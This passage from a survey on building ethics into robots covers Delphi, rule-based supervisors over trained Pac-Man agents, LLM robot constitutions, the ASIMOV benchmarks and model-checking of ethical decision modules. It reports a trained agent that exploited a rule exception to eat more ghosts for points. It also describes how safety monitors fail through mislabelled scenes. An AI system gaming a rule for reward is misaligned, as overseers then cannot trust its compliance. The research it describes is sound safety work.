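A model can also learn from human verdicts instead of rewards. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained an early neural network of this kind on dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible. According to Abel and colleagues, its two main faults were that nobody could read the rules it had learned and that it was very sensitive to the mix of training examples. If one actor appeared more often than another in the examples, the network could learn different rules for each.

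The best-known large-scale attempt to teach a machine ethics from human judgements is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Users could type in an action and get a short verdict. Delphi's verdicts changed with context in ways that would take many rules to capture. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

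In the first version of the paper, human evaluators accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time, without special training. These figures measured agreement on questions similar to the training examples. Members of the public soon found less familiar questions that Delphi answered badly. It approved of genocide if it "makes everybody happy", probably because that phrase usually accompanies harmless actions. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes the model as a predictor of the moral judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledges the model's biases and limited cultural awareness.

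General language models have since improved a great deal, and people often like their moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with that of the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may be responding partly to fluent writing. The letters to the column also described each problem in words, which a robot would have to do for itself.

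In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the models they tested favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. A robot on its way to a fridge might ask such a model "Should I leave my route?" or "Should I carry on to the fridge?" and get a "no" either way. The researchers traced these biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

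Those models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations ago, so the findings cannot show how often today's models make the same mistakes. But they suggest a simple test that a manufacturer could run before installing a model in a robot, which is to describe each situation to the model in several wordings, with action and inaction swapped, and count the contradictions in its answers.

### Reasons and revisions

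In the hallway, a robot trained by reinforcement learning would make the detour if its training had included enough similar situations and a large enough weight. It would probably decide quickly, since it only has to look up or compute the policy's action. A moral-judgement model would first need a description of the scene, and its judgement would depend a good deal on whether the description mentioned that the person was looking at a phone.

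Neither the trained policy nor the language model could provide a reliable explanation of its choice, as the 2019 Bristol layer can. The policy chose the detour because the detour had a higher estimated total reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance (2022)* describes a method that learns separate estimates for the task and for ethical compliance and combines them. From a log of both estimates, an investigator could at least see that the ethical one had decided the choice, but not which facts about the person or the hatch had produced it. A language model can write a fluent justification, but the text may not reflect what determined its answer.

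Revising a value is also harder with a trained policy. Suppose the family decides that the robot interrupts people too often. In an ordered list, an engineer can change a threshold and calculate which of yesterday's decisions would have changed. With a trained policy, the engineer changes the weight, retrains the robot and looks at what it does. In the rubbish game, raising the weight from 5.5 to 6.5 changes nothing, while raising it from 6.9 to 7.1 changes the best policy. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles (2025)* similarly found that small shifts in priorities could abruptly change the path selected for an overtaking car.

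The Bristol layer's thresholds can also cause sudden changes in behaviour, but anyone with the rules and the measured distances can work out by hand where these occur. The weights at which a trained robot changes its behaviour are known in advance only for environments small enough to solve completely. A judgement model has no such weight to adjust. Its owners can add examples or reword its instructions to stop it flagging the family's trips to the cellar, but they then have to test whether it still flags a child heading for the open hatch.

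## Combining learned models with explicit rules in one supervising layer

Several groups have tried to combine the wide coverage of trained models with the readability of hand-written rules in one robot or game-playing agent. Explicit rules can filter a trained controller's actions, a learned model can supply the facts or risk estimates to which a rule then applies, or a language model can read and apply rules written in ordinary English.

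### A rule book over a trained player

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based filter on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets for points and avoiding two ghosts. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. An agent trained on the score alone learns to hunt them. In the version the researchers call "vegan", the supervisor adds a rule against eating ghosts, which was not part of the training.

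On every move, the supervisor works like this:

1. The agent sends it the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and all the available moves.
2. The supervisor turns this information into logical facts and adds the relevant rules. A theorem prover then derives which moves are obligatory and which are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves. If one move is obligatory, it passes on only that one.
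4. The trained policy picks the move with the highest expected score from those that remain.

The rules use defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion can lapse when an exception or a stronger rule applies, as often happens in law. In the hallway, the rules might look like this:

| Type of rule | Hallway example |
|---|---|
| Counts-as rule, which links a concrete action to a general concept | Driving on counts as abandoning someone if they are close to the open hatch |
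| Defeasible rule, which holds unless something overrides it | The robot must not abandon anyone |
| Defeater, which blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite | If the person has said they know about the hatch, the ban does not follow |
| Strict rule, which has no exceptions | The robot must not push anyone into the hatch |
| Priority between rules | The ban on abandoning people outranks the duty to obey orders |

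Arkin's governor checks one proposed attack at a time. The supervisor receives every available action and can make one compulsory, so it could require the detour to the hatch. If the rules only forbid driving on, however, the trained policy picks whichever remaining action delivers the drink soonest, which may be a different route around the person. To get the robot to help, the designers would have to add a duty to warn or intercept.

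Sometimes every available move breaks a rule. The supervisor then considers each move in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and calculates

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor keeps the move with the highest score, or lets the policy choose if several tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who proposed preferring the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The score is simple to compute, but it doesn't reflect how serious each breach is. Suppose intercepting the person breaks three minor rules, about touching people, blocking paths and being late, while driving on breaks only the rule against abandoning someone. If nothing else differs, the supervisor chooses to drive on. ETHAN ranks its concerns, so it would decide based on the most serious breach.

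### What the games revealed

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested the supervisor in batches of 1,000 games. These are the results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
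| Also stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also stay out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts removed nearly all the violations without affecting the number of wins. The score fell because the agent could no longer earn points from ghosts. The larger test usefully corrected the 2021 result, in which an agent with less training ate no ghosts in 100 games.

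The supervisor saves a report of every violation, and these reports show why the remaining violations occurred. In almost every case, scared ghosts had trapped Pac-Man from both sides, so any move, including standing still, risked eating one. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it did not keep him out of the trap. Similarly, once the household robot has driven past the person, it may no longer be able to stop them from reaching the hatch.

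The last two rows of the table show the results of broader bans meant to prevent such traps. Staying away from whole areas made winning impossible because those areas also contained food that Pac-Man had to eat. With a ban on touching power pellets, the agent could still have won, but it usually didn't. Its policy had been trained without the ban and kept ranking the forbidden move highest. Sometimes the next-best move was to stop, so Pac-Man stood still until a ghost caught him. A household robot with a new ban on approaching the hatch might likewise stop in the hall because its policy has never learned another way to the kitchen.

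In one version, an exception to the rules let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely after his first violation. He broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the extra points for later ghosts, which led it into more situations where eating the first ghost was unavoidable. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

The logic can also express a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that arises when another duty has been broken. In the philosophical example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. The equivalent rule for Pac-Man was to stand still if he had to eat a ghost. When the researchers added this rule to a recorded case in which he was trapped, the supervisor recommended only stopping. A household robot that must not knock people over could also have a duty to stay with anyone it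 does knock over.

The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds, plus about 45 milliseconds when the supervisor had to find the least bad move. That would be fast enough for the hallway. However, the game supplied exact positions for two ghosts, and the set of rules and facts rarely contained more than 50 rules. Neufeld and colleagues expect the method to struggle where an agent must process a lot of data very quickly.

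### Moving the rules into training

The group's later work uses the rules during training, because a policy that has learned under them should be less likely to enter traps. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the supervisor determines when to punish the agent. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses and improves these techniques.

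In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) replaced the theorem prover with a set of violation conditions, each with its own penalty. They chose penalties over rewards because an agent can comply with a rule even when it has no opportunity to break it. A robot that earned a point for every moment in which it abandoned nobody could collect points by waiting in an empty hallway.

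*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the newest version, which trains neural networks. It expresses each violation as a formula about a sequence of events, and a small state machine tracks whether the sequence has occurred. This allows duties with deadlines. One rule requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100, much as a robot might have to warn someone before they reach the hatch. When this duty outranked the ban on eating ghosts, the better of two training methods missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the ideal of exactly one.

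When the ban was the only rule, the new agents ate 0.005 to 0.009 ghosts per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two other methods. Under a "vegetarian" rule that protects only one of the ghosts, the methods performed about equally. The ghost-hunting agent under the original supervisor ate about 0.04 ghosts per game, but it played in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid.

Someone still has to set the penalties. The 2022 method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates a sufficient weight, but an exact calculation is too expensive for a game of this size. Neufeld and colleagues instead ran 100 trials for each set of rules, with penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. For the ban on eating ghosts, the best penalty was 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. They compared the resulting policies with this formula:

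ζ = game score + Σ b^(rank of norm) × compliance with norm

The game score and compliance are fractions of their maximum, and *b* sets how much rank matters. With *b* = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a norm is worth ten points of compliance with the norm ranked just below it. A very large *b* gives a strict order of priority, which Neufeld and colleagues want to avoid. Under such an order, a driverless car that ranked avoiding collisions first would never drive. In their tests, raising *b* slightly improved compliance with the top norm but made compliance with the lower one much worse.

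This design no longer checks the agent while it runs, and engineers must retrain the agent to change a rule. A single long training run took about five hours. With the original supervisor, they can edit a rule without changing the policy. The two could work together, with training to keep the agent out of traps and the supervisor to catch the remaining mistakes. In 2022 the group also suggested using the supervisor as a final check on an ethical planner like the one in the 2019 Bristol layer.

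### A risk score from a text classifier

In a second kind of design, a learned model supplies an estimate and a rule acts on it. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) proposes a design of this kind for a robot arm. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network with explicit logic.

A cycle starts with a written description of the task, such as "hand the knife to the child". DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability *p* that the action is unethical. It learned to do this from ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then calculates a risk score:

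*R* = 0.6 *p* + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures how far apart the two labels' probabilities are. If *p* is 0.9, the score is about 0.6. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, the governor overrides the task and moves the arm to a safe pose.

The two extra terms never change the outcome. With only two labels, both depend entirely on *p*, and *R* always rises with *p*, so any threshold on *R* separates tasks exactly as some threshold on *p* alone would. The design is also less symbolic than its name suggests. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe reasoning about obligations and formal conditions for compliance, but their published algorithm contains only the classifier, the score and the threshold.

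The classifier's results were weak:

| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Actually acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Actually unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The classifier's accuracy was 73%, while always answering "acceptable" would have scored 54%. It missed about a third of the unacceptable cases, and it produced more misses than false alarms. A conservative safety filter should do the reverse, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the classifier's behaviour as consistent with one. During training, its error on the training examples fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 while its error on unseen examples rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75, which suggests that it was memorising the training examples.

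They tested the governor on simulated task descriptions, without a physical robot. They call it a real-time system but report no response time, and they publish neither the threshold nor a comparison with another governor. They plan to add vision, sensing of nearby people and trials on real robots. Without vision or sensing, the governor would approve "bring the drink from the fridge" whatever was happening in the hallway, because the description doesn't mention a person or a hatch.

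### Rules in plain English

Language models can process rules written in English, which removes the reason roboticists once gave for dismissing Asimov's laws as unprogrammable. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of written rules, called a "constitution", at the start of the model's prompt. The model also receives a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the rules.

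In their example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model classified this as a violation, cited a rule about addressing hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. A check like this could suggest an alternative as well as veto an action. In the hallway, it might reject "continue to the fridge" and suggest warning the person, although the fridge errand itself is harmless.

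People could write the constitution, but Sermanet and colleagues generate most of theirs from data:

1. They take an ordinary photo of a home or office, from a robot's camera or one worn by a person.
2. A model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
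4. It writes rules that would prevent the undesirable ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

This produces far too many rules, so the researchers tried several ways to shorten the list. One groups the rules by theme and summarises them, which turned 765 rules into a constitution of 306 lines. Another adds a rule to the constitution only if the rule isn't already covered and creates no ethical conflict. This method agreed best with human judgements.

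A further process amends the rules. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For instance, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the process changes the law to allow the robot to minimise harm. In the hallway, the rule "block anyone approaching an open hatch" would stop the owner from fetching wine, so the process might add the exception "unless they know it is open".

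GenEth also refines its rules with new cases, but ethicists judge those cases. Here a model supplies the case, the verdict and the amendment, and people review the text afterwards. Amending raised one generated constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. It also made the rules more general and, after ten rounds, quite verbose. A general rule such as "minimise harm" covers more situations, but it leaves most of the ethical judgement to the model that applies it.

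Sermanet and colleagues instructed a model to reverse its own sense of right and wrong, and found that long, prescriptive constitutions then worked better than short ones. A short constitution depends more on the model's own good values. They also give sensible reasons for providing written rules even to a model with common sense: small, fast models may lack safety knowledge, knowledge varies between models, and people can read and edit a shared text.

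### What ASIMOV scores

The same team released the ASIMOV benchmark to measure these judgements, using the altered photos, ethical dilemmas, and situations based on reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments. A model judges whether each instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of answers that match human labels. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises bad instructions, but not whether a robot then acts safely.

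*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of developing danger and tests whether models respect a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model it covered had a constraint violation rate of at least 30%. Those models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller models, or models with less computing time, usually did worse, which is a problem when a robot has only a second or two to act before someone reaches a hatch.

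On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Explained*, a newsletter article, describes it as a test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's other software and asks a person for clarification when needed. Google DeepMind calls Gemini Robotics ER 2, which reasons about what the robot sees, its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. IT Brief UK reported that claim without a score, so its report doesn't show how much the model improved on the 30% figure. *ARC* also argues that such a benchmark doesn't settle what a specific robot should be allowed to do at a specific site.

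In a robot, the model would be only one part of the safety system. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered system in which a model reasons about safety before acting and lower-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a separate, protected module that checks every instruction from the main model against the constitution before it reaches the robot's body, but they have not built the complete system. The design closely resembles an ethical governor, with a language model in place of the constraint interpreter.

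### From written rules to temporal logic

A language model can also translate the rules and leave their enforcement to a conventional program. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety system for robots whose plans come from a language model. A separate "root-of-trust" language model combines written safety rules with information about the robot's surroundings and expresses the result as formulas in linear temporal logic. This logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A control synthesis module then uses the formulas to keep the robot's plan within the rules.

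If someone is approaching the open hatch, the root-of-trust model might write:

¬go_to_fridge U warn_person

In the formula, ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must not go to the fridge until it has warned the person, and it must eventually give the warning. The original plan, "go to the fridge, pick up the drink", fails because it leaves out the warning, so the robot has to follow a plan that includes it, such as "warn the person, go to the fridge, pick up the drink".

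*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already used temporal logic to detect and prevent violations in plans from language models. Both designs have the advantage that the last check follows exact rules and doesn't depend on how a question is worded. But if a temporal logic formula forbids the robot from ever bumping into anyone and the robot does bump into someone, no later action can make the whole sequence comply. Neufeld and colleagues chose deontic logic partly because temporal logic can't properly express what the robot ought to do after breaking a rule.

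### Who decides, and on what facts

All these designs depend on an accurate description of the scene. Suppose that the hallway is dark and the robot's vision system classifies the open hatch as a rug. The consequences depend on which component makes the final decision:

| Design | Final decision | Result if the hatch looks like a rug |
|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor | The trained policy, among the actions the rules allow | The ban on driving on does not apply, so the policy heads for the fridge |
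| Rules used only in training | The trained policy | The policy acts as it learned to act near rugs, with no further check |
| 2026 governor | The threshold on the risk score | No change, because the governor uses only the written task |
| Constitution in the prompt | The language model | The model probably finds no violation |
| Proposed safety brain | The module that checks the constitution | The same, unless it has a better source of information |
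| RoboGuard | The control synthesis module | The formula about the hatch is missing, so the plan passes |

The Pac-Man experiments show this problem on a small scale. In one game, Pac-Man and a ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule did not apply, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. In the 2026 work, agents that learned from images broke the vegetarian rule about twice as often as agents trained by the same method that were given the ghosts' positions and other features directly. Scared ghosts turn very pale, which makes the protected one hard to tell from the other. Neufeld and colleagues also warn that mislabelling scenes during training would lead to missed or undeserved punishments.

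Errors accumulate when a rule needs several facts. To intercept only people who need help, the robot must recognise that the hatch is open, that someone is approaching it, and that they haven't noticed it. If it gets each fact right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time. The errors may also share a cause, such as poor light, and a second model given the same image may then make the same mistake.

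The designers can choose what happens when a fact is missing. By default, the supervisor treats an undetected hatch as shut. A rule could instead treat any unidentified dark patch as an open hatch. That would protect more people, but the robot might then behave like the Pac-Man that had to stay off the power pellets, and stop in the hall whenever the light was poor. As a compromise, the robot could slow down and call out a warning when the vision system's confidence is low, which would do little harm if the patch turned out to be a rug.

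## Proving that a rule-based layer follows its rules

The part of an ethical layer that applies the rules receives only a short list of facts about each situation, so engineers can test it on every list it could receive, even though a household robot could meet an endless variety of situations. Bremner and colleagues did this with the decision module of their 2019 layer, which compares tasks by ordered rules based on Asimov's laws. They think a system that could damage something a community values should be checked as strictly as a safety-critical machine.

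Dennis explains the method in her slides with an agent that has just two rules:

1. If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
2. If you believe there is a path, follow it.

The agent can believe there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither. To prove that it always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle, an engineer can use a model checker, which runs the agent on all four combinations of beliefs and looks for a failure. If the rule for stopping comes first and the agent uses the first rule that applies, the checker finds no failure. If someone swaps the rules, an agent with both beliefs follows the path instead, and the checker shows the engineer that case as a counterexample.

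### Taking the module out of the robot

Bremner and colleagues separated the decision module from the rest of the robot and connected it to an artificial environment, a program that supplies inputs in place of the simulator and planner. The check runs like this:

1. The environment tells the module which tasks exist. It may also add the belief that danger is close.
2. When the module needs to compare two tasks, the environment supplies a result. For the danger to the person, this is "task 1 is better", "task 2 is better" or "neither".
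3. The module finishes its reasoning and selects a task, or selects nothing.
4. The model checker tests whether the specification holds, goes back to the last input and supplies a different one.
5. It continues until it has tried every combination.

Model checking needs a finite number of cases, but distances can take infinitely many values, so the environment supplies the results of distance comparisons instead.

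The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on Java programs, but the decision module is written in Python. The researchers therefore wrote software that automatically builds a Java model of the module. This software can handle only simple code; for instance, the part of a rule that the module executes can't contain loops or "if" statements. However, programmers don't have to rewrite their program by hand in a modelling language, as many other methods require. AJPF checks the Java model, not the Python code that runs on the robot, so a mistake in the translation could undermine the result. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python.

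### Asimov's laws as formulas

The specification uses linear temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". AJPF adds operators for agents. B(*x*) means that the module believes *x*, and P(*x*) here means that *x* is among the comparison results the module has received.

In the table, "chosen(1)" means task 1 is the current task. "person(1, 2)" means task 1 is better than task 2 for the person's safety, once the module has applied its threshold. The terms "order" and "robot" work the same way for the distance to an ordered destination and for the robot's own safety.

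| Law | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| First: protect people | If the module has chosen task 1, task 2 is not better for the person | □(B(chosen(1)) → ¬P(person(2, 1))) |
| Second: obey | If it has chosen task 1 although task 2 follows the order better, task 1 is better for the person | □(B(chosen(1)) ∧ P(order(2, 1)) → P(person(1, 2))) |
| Third: protect itself | If it has chosen task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 is better for the person or follows the order better | □(B(chosen(1)) ∧ P(robot(2, 1)) → P(person(1, 2)) ∨ P(order(1, 2))) |

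Suppose the owner has ordered the robot to go to the fridge, but it steps in front of someone near the cellar hatch instead. The second formula allows this only if stepping in keeps the person safer than continuing to the fridge would.

These formulas follow the paper's prose because two of its three printed formulas don't match the prose. The printed first-law formula forbids the module from choosing a task that is better for the person than the alternative, so any rescue would violate it. AJPF would have rejected that formula, so the researchers must have checked a different one.

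The printed third-law formula swaps the person and the robot, so it only constrains cases where the module chooses a task although another is better for the person. A correct module never does this, so the formula is true however the module treats the robot's own safety. We therefore can't tell from a successful check whether the researchers used the printed formula or the intended one, though they have published the code. Verification in general carries this risk, because a badly written specification can also pass.

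The reported checks also cover only the case where someone has given the robot an order. None of the formulas tests the designers' own final step, which compares walking distances or waiting times.

### From 43 seconds to three days

Bremner and colleagues ran the checks on a desktop computer with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Tasks | Inputs | States explored | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
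| Two | Unrestricted | 1,192 | 43, 48 and 52 seconds |
| Three | Unrestricted | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Restricted by consistency assumptions | 1,708,076 | About 64, 73 and 76 hours |

A "state" here is one configuration of the module and its inputs during a run. The module passed all three checks for two tasks, and for three tasks with restricted inputs.

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and the published description shows where it comes from. For each pair of tasks, the environment chooses one of three results for each of the three laws and one of two results each for walking distance and waiting time, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The belief that danger is close may be present or absent, which doubles the total.

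| Tasks | Pairs to compare | Combinations of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 2 × 108 = 216 |
| Three | 3 | 2 × 108³ = 2,519,424 |
| Five | 10 | 2 × 108¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁰ |

These are counts of possible inputs if every comparison varies freely, not AJPF's reported state counts. Adding one task multiplies these input counts by more than 11,000.

The choice of tool made matters worse. AJPF builds on software designed to run a program's real code, which is slow but means the result applies to the code itself. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their checking was slow without this advantage, because they gave AJPF a model instead of the real code.

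They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three. In their rescue trials, however, the module compared five, since the controller's two destinations stayed on the list. This tool could not feasibly check five tasks, but a short argument by hand covers them. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task. A task that beats another is never worse for the person, however many others are on the list, and similar reasoning works for the other two laws. The rules are therefore sound for any number of tasks. The model checker is still useful for finding mistakes in the program, such as two comparisons in the wrong order, and a mistake that appears only with four or more tasks seems unlikely in such short code.

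### A module that chooses nothing

All three formulas start from the condition that the module has chosen a task. A module that never chose anything would satisfy them perfectly and leave the robot without instructions. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the module always chooses something:

◇(B(chosen(1)) ∨ B(chosen(2)) ∨ B(chosen(3)))

AJPF soon found a counterexample. Because the environment chose each comparison result independently, the results could form a cycle in which intercepting the person early was safer for them than intercepting late, intercepting late was safer than continuing to the fridge, and continuing was safer than intercepting early. No task in this cycle beats both of the others, so the module selects none.

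No three distances could produce this circle. If 2.0 m is safer than 1.8 m and 1.8 m is safer than 0.6 m, then 2.0 m is safer than 0.6 m. The failure was a false alarm, caused by an environment that allowed impossible inputs. The researchers therefore built a constrained environment with two assumptions:

- Each separate comparison is transitive, which means that if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, then *a* is better than *c*.
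- The overall comparison, which combines all the steps, is also transitive, and two different tasks never beat each other.

The constrained environment gives AJPF far fewer inputs to try. Just requiring the separate comparisons to be transitive reduces the number of combinations for three tasks from 2,519,424 to 493,848, by a similar calculation. In this environment, AJPF proved in about three days that the module always chooses a task.

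Such assumptions need care, because an engineer could make a proof miss a real fault by assuming that the fault never happens. The assumption about the overall comparison is especially strong, since it describes the module's own behaviour as well as the outside world. Bremner and colleagues support it in their supplementary material with informal hand proofs from ordinary facts about distances and times.

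Those proofs assume that no two tasks ever have the same distance or time. Suppose nobody is near the hatch and the controller proposes two routes that both reach the fridge and keep everyone far enough from danger. The routes tie on all three laws. If the simulator also gives both a waiting time of zero, the module selects neither, although either would do. The model checking never covered such a case, because the environment always ranked one task ahead on waiting time. The researchers left removing this assumption to future work. Choosing the first of several equally good tasks would probably be enough.

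### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Engineers can also check some assumptions after the robot enters the house. In Bremner and colleagues' method, the engineer writes the assumptions as a trace expression, a formal description of the sequences of events that may occur. Software converts it into the environment for the model checker and into a runtime monitor, a program that watches the finished robot. Because both come from the same description, the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof used.

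If the monitor detects a violation, the robot is operating in an "unverified" state and can react. In the hallway, two tasks with identical scores might trigger the monitor, and the robot could stop and call out a warning. Someone has to choose this fallback in advance and decide whether it is safe, because a robot that stops in the hall will not keep anyone from reaching the hatch.

The monitor can detect a violated assumption only if an engineer has written it down and the robot has the data to check it. Identical scores are easy to detect from the robot's own data, but a wrongly mapped hatch is not, because all the distances calculated from its mapped position will be consistent with each other.

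### The same idea on a five-by-five grid

Four years earlier, Dennis and colleagues had tried to verify the consequence engine that Winfield, Blum and Liu tested on e-puck robots. Because AJPF needed Java, they rebuilt the engine in a new language. They modelled the robot's surroundings as well as its choices, using a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

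The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They then proved a weaker property: if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

They also exported the model to PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities. It found that the first person never fell in and the second did with a probability of 0.71875. From those figures, the model can be set beside the 2014 experiments:

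| Result | E-puck experiments | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person saved | About 58% | 100% |
| Both people saved | 9% | 28% |

The second person fell in so often because the robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between the robot and that person. The weaker property still held for this person because it applies only when the robot has a safe path. Someone who read only the list of proved properties might not realize that this person usually fell in.

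Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference from the experiments mainly to their crude grid, and also to the different behaviour of the simulated people. Checking on this grid also could not have revealed the dithering that often stopped the real robot from saving anyone, because the simulated robot reaches any square in a single step and so can't turn back halfway.

The researchers had more success when they checked the engine without modelling a particular environment. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF proved that if the engine selects an action that lets the person fall in, every other action would do so too. It also proved that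 the engine lets the robot fall in only if every other action would let the person or the robot fall in or involve the person in a collision.

Bremner and colleagues concluded from this attempt that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is mixed in with the rest of a Python program. They therefore kept the 2019 module's rules separate from its other code and automated the translation, so that the model would stay closer to the code.

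### Checking the ranking and checking the result

The developers of ETHAN, the language that ranks an aircraft's plans by the worst concerns they might violate, checked their agent in several ways. Dennis lists three, which differ in what the model checker varied:

| What varied | What stayed fixed | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Which concerns each plan violated | Nothing else, since the plans had no particular content | The agent always chose the least unethical plan |
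| Which plans were available | The plans and their consequences | The agent landed on a road only if no suitable field was available |
| Whether each plan succeeded | The plans and their consequences | The agent always chose the least unethical plan |

In the landing example, the aircraft might have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines, or a field with people in it. Each may or may not be available, so the check only has to cover 16 combinations. The policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It treats the road and the power lines as equally bad because both put property at risk. A pilot might disagree, since hitting a power line could also bring down the aircraft.

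Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, distinguish two kinds of property. The first kind states that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least bad option. The second states that the rules produce the known right answer in a specific scenario. The 2019 proofs concern the first kind. They confirmed that the module followed its priorities, but did not cover whether those priorities matched the values of the people affected.

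People who read and approve a system's rules can still miss a serious fault in them. Dennis and Fisher give the example of their smart home, which failed to evacuate people during a fire because turning on the lights used electricity. Most readers would have approved its scores, which looked harmless. Even the researchers who built the system overlooked the problem, and they couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards recording the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

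A scenario property could catch this mistake because it tests the result, however reasonable the scores look. For example, it could require the house to evacuate people if there is a fire, whatever the time of day. For the household robot, an engineer could specify that if someone is approaching the open hatch without noticing it and the robot can reach them, the robot must not carry on to the fridge. People who disagree about ethical theories could still agree on this requirement.

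### Rules that change with the context

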